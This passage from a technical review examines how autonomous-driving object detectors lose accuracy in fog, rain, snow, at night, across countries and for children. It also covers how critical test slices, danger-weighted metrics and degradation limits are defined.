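|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
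| Clear day | 4,242 | 63.9% | – | 55% | 45% | 75% |
| Fog | 238 | 57.3% | 10% | 45% | 55% | 72% |
| Snow | 778 | 57.5% | 10% | 47% | 53% | 81% |
| Rain | 1,826 | 48.8% | 24% | 42% | 58% | 72% |
| Night | 829 | 41.8% | 35% | 36% | 64% | 74% |

Precision hardly changes between a clear day and night, so the loss is mainly missed people rather than false detections. The miss rate is high even on a clear day, partly because the test includes distant people only a few pixels tall. A driving system wouldn't miss 45% of the people directly in front of it.

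Ranking detectors by relative drop can also favour a less accurate one. Faster R-CNN had the smallest drop at night and the best grade on the study's own robustness scale, which rates detectors by the share of their score they keep. But its mAP at night was 27.8%, below YOLO11m's 31.7%. DETR's large drop is weak evidence about transformers in general, because DETR did badly even on clear days.

The comparison mixes the effect of the weather with the effects of a new place and camera. BDD100K shows American roads, while ETH Zurich recorded ACDC mainly in Switzerland with different equipment. YOLO11m's score for cars barely changed in fog and rose slightly in snow, which suggests that changing datasets did little harm to car detection. Its score for buses fell by 58% in snow, which weather alone can hardly explain, since car detection in the same images did not get worse. Swiss buses may look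 different from American ones, or the 68 buses in the snow images may have been unusually hard to detect. ACDC also contains pictures of the same places in good conditions, and testing on those would have helped separate the two effects.

*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) avoids this problem by simulating the change from day to night within a single dataset, BDD100K. The detector trained on daytime images still did much worse on night images, so darkness itself probably causes much of the loss in Mahin and colleagues' test too.

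Mahin and colleagues also compared the detectors' confidence scores with how often their boxes were correct. For the YOLO models, the average mismatch stayed at about 0.02 or less in every condition. For Faster R-CNN, it rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain, and for DETR, from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. Calibration evidently doesn't get worse under distribution shift in every detector, although Abrecht and colleagues' general warning might suggest that it does. This measure covers only the boxes that a detector produces, so YOLO11m could have well-calibrated scores and still miss 64% of people at night.

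### Simulated weather for lidar and 3D detectors

Many tests of lidar detectors simulate bad weather instead of recording it. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023) defines 27 kinds of artificial corruption, from snow to misaligned sensors, each at five levels of severity. The resulting benchmarks include KITTI-C, built from the KITTI dataset of clear days around Karlsruhe, Germany, and nuScenes-C, built from the nuScenes dataset, whose recordings from Boston and Singapore include rain and night. The detectors were trained on the original data, and the drops below are averages over the five levels.

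| Detector | Sensors | Benchmark | Score on original data | Relative drop in rain | In fog | In snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | Lidar | KITTI-C | 84.4% | 39% | 6% | 38% |
| Focals Conv | Lidar and camera | KITTI-C | 85.9% | 52% | 48% | 60% |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | nuScenes-C | 59.3% | 5% | 26% | 6% |
| BEVFormer | Camera | nuScenes-C | 41.7% | 40% | 21% | 86% |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and camera | nuScenes-C | 68.5% | 3% | 21% | 8% |

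The lidar detectors lost far more accuracy in rain on KITTI-C than on nuScenes-C. The benchmark paper suggests that nuScenes prepares detectors better because its training data already contain rain. That is plausible, but the scoring rules also differ. KITTI requires a car's predicted three-dimensional box to reach an IoU of 0.7 with the true box, while nuScenes checks only the distance between the boxes' centres on the ground. If rain removes some of a car's lidar points, the detector may put a badly fitting box in the right place, which would fail on KITTI but could pass on nuScenes.

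Newer detectors have almost eliminated the weather losses on these benchmarks. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboDistill, a detector that combines lidar with image features from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a vision model trained on more than 11 million images. RoboDistill scored 88.1% on the original KITTI data. On KITTI-C, it lost at most 2.6 percentage points, scoring 86.8% in rain, 85.8% in fog and 85.5% in snow.

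However, the group had first trained the image model to restore pictures damaged by the benchmark's own types of corruption. Without that step, the detector scored only 56.8% in rain, 69.3% in fog and 58.0% in snow. RoboDistill therefore shows how well training can prepare a detector for a known list of disturbances, but it is much weaker evidence about disturbances outside that list. Song and colleagues also point out that the benchmark's severity levels don't correspond to physical quantities such as visibility, so nobody can match a drop in score on KITTI-C to a real rainstorm.

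### From one country to another

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained the lidar detector PointRCNN separately on each of five datasets and tested each version on all five. On Waymo's American data, the version trained on Waymo reached an average precision of 85.3% for unobstructed cars within 30 metres, while the version trained on KITTI reached 11.9%. On KITTI's data, the version trained on KITTI reached 82.5% and the version trained on Waymo reached 13.1%.

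Differences in car size explain most of this loss. The best-selling vehicle in the United States at the time was a pickup about 5 metres long, while Germany's was a 4-metre Volkswagen Golf. *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) puts the difference in average size between Waymo's and KITTI's cars at 30.2% in width and 23.4% in length. Suppose a detector trained on Waymo centres its box perfectly on a German car but makes the box too large by these percentages. Seen from above, the car lies entirely inside the box, so the shared area is the car and the total area is the box:

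IoU = 1 / (1.302 × 1.234) ≈ 0.62

The test requires an overlap of 0.7, so the box fails even though the detector found the car and placed it correctly. Wang and colleagues corrected the detector using only the average car size in the new country, which anyone can estimate from sales or registration figures. The correction raised average precision for nearby cars by 41.4 points.

Such an error is usually much less serious in traffic than a missed car. A 4-metre box centred on a 5-metre pickup puts the pickup's rear bumper half a metre too far away, which could matter in slow traffic or when parking, but a car using the detector would still brake for the pickup. The fall from 85.3% to 11.9% therefore doesn't mean that a detector trained in Germany misses most American cars.

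Sensors differ between the datasets too. The nuScenes lidar has only 32 beams, so it records very few points on distant cars. The detector trained on nuScenes did better on some other datasets than on nuScenes itself when scored on boxes seen from above. Wang and colleagues concluded that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training.

Differences in colour and lighting between cities also cause problems for camera detectors. According to *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (2026), transformer-based detectors tend to memorise the colours, lighting and sensor textures of the city in their training data. The paper proposes altering the training images so that the detector relies more on shape. *Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility*, a survey from November 2026, describes losses between countries as substantial and an open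 problem, and attributes them partly to object size, sensors and road layout.

### Children, skin tone and posture

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images, after labelling the people in them by age and gender. For skin tone, they used existing labels in BDD100K. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. In the final version of the study, the detectors missed on average 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The average miss rates by day and night were:

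| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, both by day and at night. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the data contain only 591 children, 71 of them at night. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) also found that children were missed more often by all 24 detectors it examined, which were among the leading ones of the time.

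A likely reason is that children look smaller in the image. A child 1.2 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres has the same height in pixels as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. Li and colleagues found that missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes, as children do. They did not compare children and adults of equal height in pixels, so other causes, such as scarce training examples, may contribute. Distance matters more to a car than the number of pixels, because it has to stop within the same 20 metres whether the person ahead is a child or an adult.

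A more accurate detector doesn't necessarily have more equal miss rates across groups. Faster R-CNN was among the most accurate of the eight, missing only 4.5% of adults by day, but it missed 25% of children. The gap in percentage points was about average, but the miss rate for children was more than five times the rate for adults.

The evidence on skin tone is much weaker than many reports suggest. An early version of Li and colleagues' study gave a miss rate 7.5 percentage points higher for people with darker skin, and King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* spread this figure. Almost all of the gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with gaps of 31 and 28 points, while the other six averaged about 0.2 points. In the final version, these two detectors missed fewer people with darker skin than with lighter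 skin, and the overall gap shrank to 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. The study also found no significant average gap by day or at night.

An earlier paper by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) did report worse detection of people with darker skin, but it covered only one dataset and two general object detectors. The question remains open, so a developer would have to measure the difference on its own system. In Li and colleagues' data, low light had a much larger effect than skin tone, with miss rates roughly 17 to 20 points higher at night for both skin-tone groups. A gap between women and men also opened at night, when six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women, though the average difference across all eight was only 3.4 points.

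*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of posture on detection in a much larger sample, 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors tested missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. People seen from the side, as those crossing the road usually are, had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than those facing the car and 6.3 points higher than those facing away. People with straight legs close together, as when waiting at a kerb, had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than people with their legs apart or bent.

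The miss rate was on average 21.1 points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was out of sight, compared with 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for parts of the head. Parked cars hide the legs in particular. The differences in posture persisted among people at least 110 pixels tall, so small size doesn't explain them.

These gaps are small compared with the effect of the confidence threshold. YOLOv12-S, the smaller of two recent YOLO models in the test, missed 20% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25 and 62% at 0.75.

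### How much training recovers

When developers know a condition in advance, they can add examples of it to the training data. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* used CycleGAN, a network that learns to turn images of one type into another without matching pairs, to produce artificial night images for training. These images improved detection considerably when few real night images were available, but the benefit shrank as the number of real ones grew.

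Domain adaptation adjusts an existing detector to new conditions, often with unlabelled data. *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026) tested this in simulated towns. A lidar detector trained in a rural town reached an average precision of 59.2% for cars in an urban one. The researchers fine-tuned it on labels that roadside sensors had generated automatically. Its scores improved consistently, and it reached 76.1% for cyclists, compared with 68.5% for a detector trained from scratch. The method needs roadside sensors in the new town, and their labels contain errors. Song and colleagues warn that domain adaptation often works poorly when the old and new conditions differ greatly.

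Training for one condition can also make a detector worse in another. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AW-MoE*, fine-tuned separate copies of L4DR, the lidar-radar detector used as a comparison in the tests on unfamiliar weather. They trained each copy on one type of weather from K-Radar, a dataset of real recordings. Each copy improved in its own weather and got worse in others. They concluded that training a single network on all weathers forces compromises, which normal weather dominates because it supplies most of the examples.

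Their alternative gives each of seven weather categories its own branch of the network, called an expert, on top of some shared layers. A small classifier looks at the camera image, estimates the weather and passes the lidar and radar features to the best-matching experts. Choosing the expert from the camera image works much better than choosing it from the lidar data:

| Weather | Correct choice from lidar data | Correct choice from camera image |
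|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Overcast | 12.0% | 100% |
| Fog | 51.9% | 97.3% |
| Rain | 76.7% | 99.0% |
| Sleet | 57.6% | 97.1% |
| Light snow | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| Heavy snow | 58.3% | 98.7% |

AW-MoE performed about 15% better in adverse weather than the best earlier methods, with little extra computing time. The experts may not account for all of the gain, because the system also uses a new way of varying the training data, in which it inserts additional objects only from scenes with the same weather.

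The evidence for a conflict between weather conditions is also less direct than it looks. Neural networks commonly forget some of what they learned when further training covers only part of the original data, so a copy fine-tuned on fog could get worse in rain even if one network could handle both after training on them together. The stronger argument for separate experts is that they improved the results, but they depend on the classifier. If the weather falls outside the seven categories, or if dirt on the lens looks like snow, the classifier still has to choose among the same experts.

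### Whether larger models lose less

Larger YOLO models did somewhat better. In Mahin and colleagues' test, the medium-sized YOLOv8m found 32% of people at night and the small YOLOv8n found 25%. The relative drop in average precision for people was 35% for the medium model and 42% for the small one. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found a smaller benefit from using the much larger YOLOv12-X instead of YOLOv12-S. At a threshold of 0.25, YOLOv12-X missed 18.9% of pedestrians and YOLOv12-S missed 19.8%, but YOLOv12-X had a wider gap between people with their legs together and apart, at 12.1 points compared with 11.4.

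Fine-tuning the small model on pedestrian data changed some gaps more than model size did. The extra miss rate for people with a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points. But the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points, and the overall miss rate at the same threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%.

Pretraining on a very large set of images didn't remove the weather losses either. Before Song and colleagues trained SAM on the benchmark's corruptions, their detector lost about a third of its score in simulated rain and snow. PV-RCNN, which uses no images, lost only slightly more in those conditions and much less in fog. Model size made little difference after the additional training, with the 100-million-parameter and 15-million-parameter versions less than one point apart in rain, fog and snow on nuScenes-C.

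*ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model that takes images and answers in text, on 200,000 examples from China and tested it on examples from Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and other countries. The model still described scenes well, but its estimates of geometry and its reasoning about driving plans declined more with the change of region. At three billion parameters, the model is small by current standards, so these results may not hold for the larger models that car companies train on their own fleet data.

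End-to-end driving models also have trouble with unfamiliar scenes. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tests them in the driving simulator CARLA by changing familiar scenarios, for example with new obstacles or altered stop signs. In one changed scenario, the driving score of the model SimLingo fell from 75.7 to 56.1, a relative drop of 26%. TransFuser++ often predicted that parked cars stood at the simulator's usual angle when they didn't, but sometimes avoided them despite this error. HiP-AD was more likely to detect an animal when its legs were clearly visible and looked human, but it then reported a pedestrian and put the bounding box around the legs.

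## How critical slices are chosen

Night, fog and snow are broad categories. A detector that misses 64% of people at night may do much better on lit streets and much worse on unlit ones in the rain, so developers divide the test data further. They can combine the conditions listed in the ODD or look for what the model's errors have in common. Both approaches produce more slices than anyone can test thoroughly, so developers must decide which ones are critical.

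### Combining the conditions of the ODD

The ODD lists attributes such as light, weather and road type. Developers add attributes of the objects, such as distance, occlusion (how much of the object is hidden) and type of road user. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) describes how engineers turn such a list into a dataset specification, in which each attribute is a dimension that the recordings must cover.

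The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, as *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) points out. Three levels of light, four kinds of weather, four distance bands, three degrees of occlusion and five types of road user make 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 720 combinations. Two more attributes with three values each, such as posture and type of road, raise this to 6,480. A test set of 10,000 objects would then average fewer than two objects per combination, far too few to measure a miss rate.

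Combinatorial testing reduces the work by requiring only that each pair of values occur together in at least one test. The seven attributes above have 266 such pairs, and a single test covers 21 of them. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), an earlier edition of ISO 21448 suggests this method.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency braking system for pedestrians. The scenarios vary the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, distance, appearance, speed and crossing angle, which gives 2,430 combinations. The paper reports pairwise coverage with 25 scenarios. But the six appearances and five crossing angles alone form 30 pairs, so at least five pairs must be missing.

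Covering a pair of conditions once shows that the system worked in one scenario, but it doesn't give a miss rate. Failures that need three conditions at once, such as a dark coat, a wet road and oncoming headlamps, can also go undetected. The 2021 review adds that neural networks can react strongly to slight changes in weather, so success in one scenario is weak evidence about similar ones.

Engineers can shorten the list by starting from triggering conditions. Fog, for example, removes more contrast at greater distances, so they have good reason to combine fog with distance but less reason to combine it with road type. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a related method, k-projection coverage, which also uses expert knowledge to limit the number of combinations. The resulting list still contains only conditions that somebody thought of, and *Probabilistic Modelling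 of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes enumerating every conceivable driving situation as impossible.

### Searching the errors for weak groups

Slice discovery starts from the model's errors. A useful slice must have a high error rate and members that share a recognisable property. Grouping all missed pedestrians together would give a 100% miss rate but wouldn't help explain why the model missed them.

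Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, search for weak slices among attributes that experts have chosen from the ODD. For a pedestrian detector, the method works as follows:

1. Run the detector on labelled images, cut out each pedestrian and record whether the detector found them.
2. Use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to assign attributes such as age, clothing colour or occlusion to each cutout.
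3. Search all single attributes and pairs of attributes with a program called SliceLine, which ranks slices by error rate and size. Most of the group's tests kept only slices with at least 1.5 times the average error rate.
4. Check 60 examples per attribute by hand to estimate how often CLIP is right, then correct the error rates and search again.

The correction matters because wrong labels mix people from outside a slice into it. Suppose 60% of CLIP's "umbrella" labels and 95% of its "no umbrella" labels are right. The detector misses 34% of the people labelled "umbrella" and 12% of those labelled "no umbrella". With p = 0.60 and q = 0.95 for the shares of correct labels, the miss rate for people who really carry umbrellas is:

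(q × 34% − (1 − p) × 12%) / (p + q − 1) = 50%

If p + q is close to 1, the labels contain almost no information, and the method discards the slice.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested this on 202,599 celebrity portraits with known attributes, using a classifier meant to recognise a person in each. Before the correction, the search ranked people with hats and pale skin as the worst slice. Hats were a real weakness, probably because the classifier treated the hat as the main object. Pale skin was wrongly flagged because CLIP recognises it poorly, and the corrected search discarded it. For women wearing hats, the correction raised the estimated error rate from 38% to 61%, closer to the true rate of 69%.

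The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test. The group found that this assumption doesn't always hold. It seems especially doubtful on the road, where darkness and occlusion make pedestrians hard for both models to recognize.

Other methods group images by similarity, without a fixed list of attributes. They can find weaknesses nobody expected, but the groups may be hard to interpret. In the portrait test, the worst slice from one such method, Domino, contained 64% of all the classifier's misses. A developer can't work out which images to collect from a slice that broad.

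Searching more combinations also produces more false positives. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested HiBug2, an earlier method that combines descriptive tags. HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices, 2,770 of them combinations of three tags, but only 36% were related to weaknesses that experts had identified. Even if none of 3,666 slices were really weak, a statistical test at the 5% level would flag about 180 of them by chance.

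Their own method uses whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model scores how well each object fits the phrase, and the method keeps the phrase only if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It produced 102 slices, 74% of them related to the experts' list. This comparison favours weaknesses that people already recognise, because the researchers had removed from the benchmark all errors outside the experts' slices.

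Human judgement can also produce a false finding. In *VISLIX* (2025), an expert suspected that snow harmed a car detector, searched for cars in snow, and adjusted a slider until the slice included 5 false detections and 8 misses. The reported recall of 0.27 implies that the slice contained 11 real cars, 3 of which the detector found. The expert may have been right about snow, but a slice adjusted to include errors will have a high error rate. To test the suspicion, a developer should fix the slice's definition before measuring the detector's performance on new recordings.

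### Stopping distance

Whether a weak slice is critical depends largely on whether the car can still avoid a collision after the error. A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 7 metres to react and 14 to brake, 21 in total. If it first detects a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, it will still be travelling at about 32 km/h when it reaches them. If it misses a pedestrian at 80 metres, it has more than four seconds to detect them before it must brake, which gives it over 40 more frames at ten frames per second.

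| Speed | Stopping distance on a dry road (7 m/s²) | On a slippery road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 16 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 39 m |
| 80 km/h | 46 m | 93 m |
| 130 km/h | 111 m | 235 m |

A slice of pedestrians within 30 metres covers the stopping distance at 50 km/h on a dry road but not on a slippery one. Snow can make pedestrians harder to detect and require the car to detect them from farther away.

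Published critical distances vary because researchers make different assumptions. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) arrive at 22 metres at only 30 km/h, because they assume a slippery road and add 6 metres to cover a safety margin and the distance from the car's rear axle to its front end. In *What Does Really Count?*, Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023) assume a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and get up to 60 metres at 50 km/h.

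The most dangerous misses involve someone in the car's path and persist until the car is only its stopping distance away. Distance alone doesn't make an error critical, because a pedestrian 15 metres away may be walking away from the road, or the tracker may have followed them since they were 40 metres away and can bridge one missed frame.

### Metrics that weight errors by danger

An evaluator can give dangerous errors more weight instead of defining a critical slice. Either approach can change which detector ranks best.

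Tests on the CityPersons dataset usually use a "reasonable" subset of pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues found that this subset consists mostly of distant people and leaves out some who are directly in front of the car. They trained four types of detector 11 times each, then scored them separately on unobstructed pedestrians within about 22 metres. In this score, they counted false detections only if they were unrelated to any real pedestrian. The types that ranked second and last on the usual score swapped places on nearby pedestrians. However, the scores for nearby pedestrians ranged only from 1.6% to 2.8%, and some differences were within the variation between training runs.

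Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, weight each object by three quantities: its current distance, how close it will pass if nobody changes speed or direction, and how soon it will get there. Each quantity x gives a weight that falls from 1 at zero to 0 at a chosen maximum Z, and the three combine into a total weight κ:

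κ_x = max(0, 1 − x²/Z²)
κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance)(1 − κ_passing)(1 − κ_time)

Nine car detectors were compared under 1,500 combinations of the three maxima. When a detection had to be within half a metre of the real car, the detectors' ranking differed from their ranking by average precision in 567 combinations. When a detection could be up to 4 metres away, the rankings differed in 1,425.

A drawback of the weights is that one high value is enough to make the total high. With a maximum distance of 50 metres, for example, a car 10 metres away gets a weight of 0.96 even if it is driving away. The ranking also depends on the chosen maxima, so developers should derive these from the speeds and roads the vehicle is intended for before comparing detectors.

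Time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, takes speed into account but can still hide how hard the car must brake. With the same half-second reaction time, a stationary obstacle four seconds ahead requires braking at 1.2 m/s² from 30 km/h but 5.2 m/s² from 130 km/h. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, therefore calculate the effort needed to avoid a collision. For a stationary object, this means solving the stopping-distance formula for the deceleration:

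a = v² / (2(d − vt))

For the pedestrian in the earlier example, the formula gives 1.3 m/s² at 80 metres and 12 m/s² at 15 metres, and the second figure is more than the car's brakes can deliver. For each missed object, the group records the highest deceleration required while the miss lasts. For each false detection, the group adds up the speed the car would lose by braking, so a false object that persists counts for more. A separate metric measures the steering needed to avoid a collision.

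On two datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the group's thresholds for critical errors. Weighting by effort also reversed one comparison on nuScenes. CenterPoint detected more nonexistent cars than AB3DMOT, another lidar system (40,172 compared with 36,239), but AB3DMOT's false cars lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more speed loss in total. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and camera, detected far fewer false cars than either but had the most critical misses, with 919 compared with 764 for CenterPoint and 696 for AB3DMOT. All three ran at the same confidence threshold despite being calibrated differently, so these figures don't show which detector is safest.

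Many of the misses classed as critical are harmless. About 90% of those involving cars on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path, because the collision check ignored lanes and allowed for a wide range of movements. A stricter check that followed only one predicted path per vehicle kept 2% of the missed objects instead of 98%, but it could overlook a car that suddenly turned. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their metrics for finding errors that deserve a closer look, not for certifying a system as safe.

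### When a weather label stands for something else

A slice can also mislead because its label doesn't describe what makes its objects easy or hard to detect. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos tested five lidar detectors on cars in two sets of winter recordings, WADS-3D from Michigan and CADC from Canada. They grouped the frames by the number of lidar points that came from falling snow. The detectors' average precision rose as snowfall increased.

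The researchers used several checks to find out why:

- **Removing the snow.** They filtered out the points from falling snow and repeated the test. Average precision improved by 6.72% on WADS-3D and hardly changed on CADC, but it still rose with snowfall on both. Falling snow did some harm, so something else must have caused the improvement.
- **Separating the errors.** Almost all of the improvement came from fewer missed cars.
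- **Ranking possible causes.** They compared snowfall with properties of the cars and scenes, using correlations and a second model trained to predict which cars the detectors would miss. The number of lidar points on a car was among the strongest predictors on both datasets, while snowfall had almost no influence.
- **Comparing the cars.** Cars in heavier snow had more lidar points. The correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC. On WADS-3D, the cars in heavier snow were not significantly closer, so distance didn't explain the difference.

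Yang and Bos think that settled snow enlarges the cars and reflects laser light back at angles where smooth paint would deflect it. Their separate measurements of clean and snow-covered cars support this, although flakes near a car may also add points to its box. The result doesn't mean that snow improves detection in general, because the study compared lighter with heavier snow, had no matching clear-weather frames, and covered only cars. Pedestrians are smaller and may not collect enough snow to gain many points.

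Snowfall and the number of points per car changed together in these recordings, so a simple comparison couldn't separate their effects. Distance can confound a weather comparison in the same way. Suppose a detector misses 10% of near and 50% of distant pedestrians in clear weather, and 15% and 55% in fog. If the clear-weather data contain equal numbers of near and distant pedestrians, the overall miss rate is 30%. If 80% of the labelled pedestrians in the foggy data are near, the overall rate is only 23%, although fog made detection worse at both distances. Comparing fog and clear weather within each distance band avoids this mistake.

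### Wrong labels and unseen pedestrians

Foggy data may contain few labelled distant pedestrians partly because annotators couldn't see them. Missing an unlabelled pedestrian isn't recorded as an error, and finding one is counted as a false detection. Suppose a detector misses 20 of the 100 labelled pedestrians in a slice, and 24 of another 30 whom the annotators overlooked. The measured miss rate is 20%, but the true rate is 44 out of 130, or 34%.

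Such omissions are common even in clear weather. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that rechecking 1,497 KITTI images raised the number of pedestrian labels from 896 to 1,567. The number of errors ranged from 4% to 76% of the original number of labels, depending on how small or doubtful a pedestrian could be and still count. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), researchers corrected the labels on 97 KITTI images and added 430 objects, 425 of them cars. Most of these cars were heavily hidden, far away or cut off by the edge of the image.

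Labels can also have the wrong class or a badly placed box. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) notes that the IoU threshold strongly affects whether an error counts as a missing or a misplaced label.

Some metrics are particularly sensitive to a single bad label. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2021), in *From Evaluation to Verification*, measured the distance up to which a model missed no pedestrian in simulated daytime scenes. That distance was 54 metres with a required IoU of 0.15 and 33 metres with 0.5. One apparent failure at about 52 metres was actually a fault in the reference data, where a single box covered two people far apart. Such a fault would barely change an average over 1,196 pedestrians, but it can determine a worst-case metric.

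Attribute labels are another source of error, since a pedestrian who isn't correctly labeled "wheelchair" or "partly hidden" won't appear in the corresponding slice. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that CLIP labels portraits well but does worse on pedestrians in street scenes, because of unusual poses, poor light and occlusion. Attribute labels are therefore likely to be least reliable in the slices where developers expect the most misses.

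Annotators can find some of the people they overlooked by checking later frames, when the car is closer, or data from another sensor, such as a thermal camera. Without this check, a low miss rate in dense fog may only mean that the annotators and the detector overlooked the same people.

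## What a ten or twenty percent limit means and where such figures come from

After choosing a critical slice and checking its labels, developers need a figure at which they will treat the model as degraded. "Ten to twenty percent" can refer to the share of objects the model misses, the drop in performance from clear conditions, the gap between the slice and the average, or the share of frames missed while the car approaches one person, so the same detector can pass under one reading and fail under another. Several published figures of this kind also come from modest sources, such as a convenient grading scale or an example in a guidance document.

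### One detector, several verdicts

Mahin and colleagues' results for detecting people with the camera detector YOLO11m show how much the verdicts can differ. Across all five conditions combined, the detector missed 51% of the 7,913 people in the test.

| Condition | Miss rate | Relative drop in recall | Relative drop in average precision | Miss rate compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
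| Clear day | 45% | – | – | 6 points lower |
| Fog | 55% | 18% | 10% | 4 points higher |
| Snow | 53% | 14% | 10% | 2 points higher |
| Rain | 58% | 24% | 24% | 7 points higher |
| Night | 64% | 34% | 35% | 13 points higher |

If the limit is a miss rate of 20%, the detector fails in every condition, even on a clear day. If the limit is a 20% relative drop in average precision, the detector passes in fog and snow but fails in rain and at night. If the limit is a gap of 20 percentage points from the average, the detector passes in every condition.

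Under a 10% limit, a fraction of a point can decide whether a detector passes. Average precision fell by 9.95% in snow and 10.22% in fog, so the detector would pass in snow and fail in fog. If the limit applied to the drop in recall instead, the detector would fail in both.

A limit is easiest to connect with harm when it refers to the absolute miss rate, provided the slice contains only people the car needs to detect. YOLO11m's 45% miss rate includes distant people whom a car doesn't yet need to detect. A 20% limit would be unreasonable for that mixed group but might be far too lenient for people within the stopping distance.

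A relative limit carries over whatever weakness the detector has in clear conditions. If the miss rate there is m and the limit on the relative drop in recall is r, the slice may have a miss rate of up to:

1 − (1 − m)(1 − r)

With a 20% limit, a detector that misses 45% of people on a clear day can miss 56% in the slice and still pass. One that misses 1% on a clear day can miss almost 21%, about twenty times its clear-day rate. The limit therefore lets poor detectors pass and allows good ones to get much worse before they fail.

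A limit on the gap between a slice's error rate and the overall rate can reject a better model. Suppose a model misses 20% of objects in the slice and 12% overall, a gap of 8 points. A new version misses 19% and 8%, so it is better on both measures, but its gap is 11 points and a 10-point limit would reject it. The gap is useful for finding groups that a detector misses more often, such as children, but a small gap doesn't mean that the error rate is low for any group.

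Counting missed frames within an encounter requires video with each person tracked from frame to frame. Suppose a car approaches 100 pedestrians and records 20 frames of each, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 300 of the 2,000 frames, or 15%. If it misses three frames of every pedestrian, each encounter stays within a 20% limit on missed frames. If it misses 15 pedestrians in all 20 frames and the rest in none, the overall miss rate is still 15%, but the car never detects those 15 people. Even three missed frames can matter if they come in a row just before the car has to brake.

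### A grading scale chosen for readability

One source of round figures is the Weather Robustness Index that Mahin and colleagues use to grade detectors. They average a detector's mAP over fog, rain, snow and night and divide the result by its mAP on clear days.

| Index | Equivalent average drop | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | Up to 10% | Highly robust |
| 0.80–0.89 | About 10–20% | Moderately robust |
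| 0.70–0.79 | About 20–30% | Moderately weak |
| Below 0.70 | More than 30% | Weak, with severe degradation |

The group grades a ten to twenty percent drop as "moderately robust". It chose these bands "for interpretability" and didn't derive them from stopping distances or accident data. The bands are reasonable for comparing detectors in a study, but they give a manufacturer no reason to adopt 0.80 as a release criterion.

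The index is also an average, so it can hide a large drop in one condition. Faster R-CNN was the only one of the five detectors to reach "moderately robust", with an index of 0.804, although its score at night fell by half. Its score rose by 7% in fog, mainly because of trucks and buses, which offset part of the loss at night. If the group had counted this gain as no change, as it does when reporting drops for single conditions, the index would have been 0.786 and the grade "moderately weak".

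YOLO11m's index instead rises from 0.747 to 0.804 if the calculation covers only people. A detector that misses 64% of people at night would then count as "moderately robust".

### The figures in two pedestrian safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues at Bosch and the University of York, 2020) sets out requirements for such an argument, using the example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing in Britain in daylight. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* adapts several of these requirements to SMIRK, its simulated emergency braking system for country roads.

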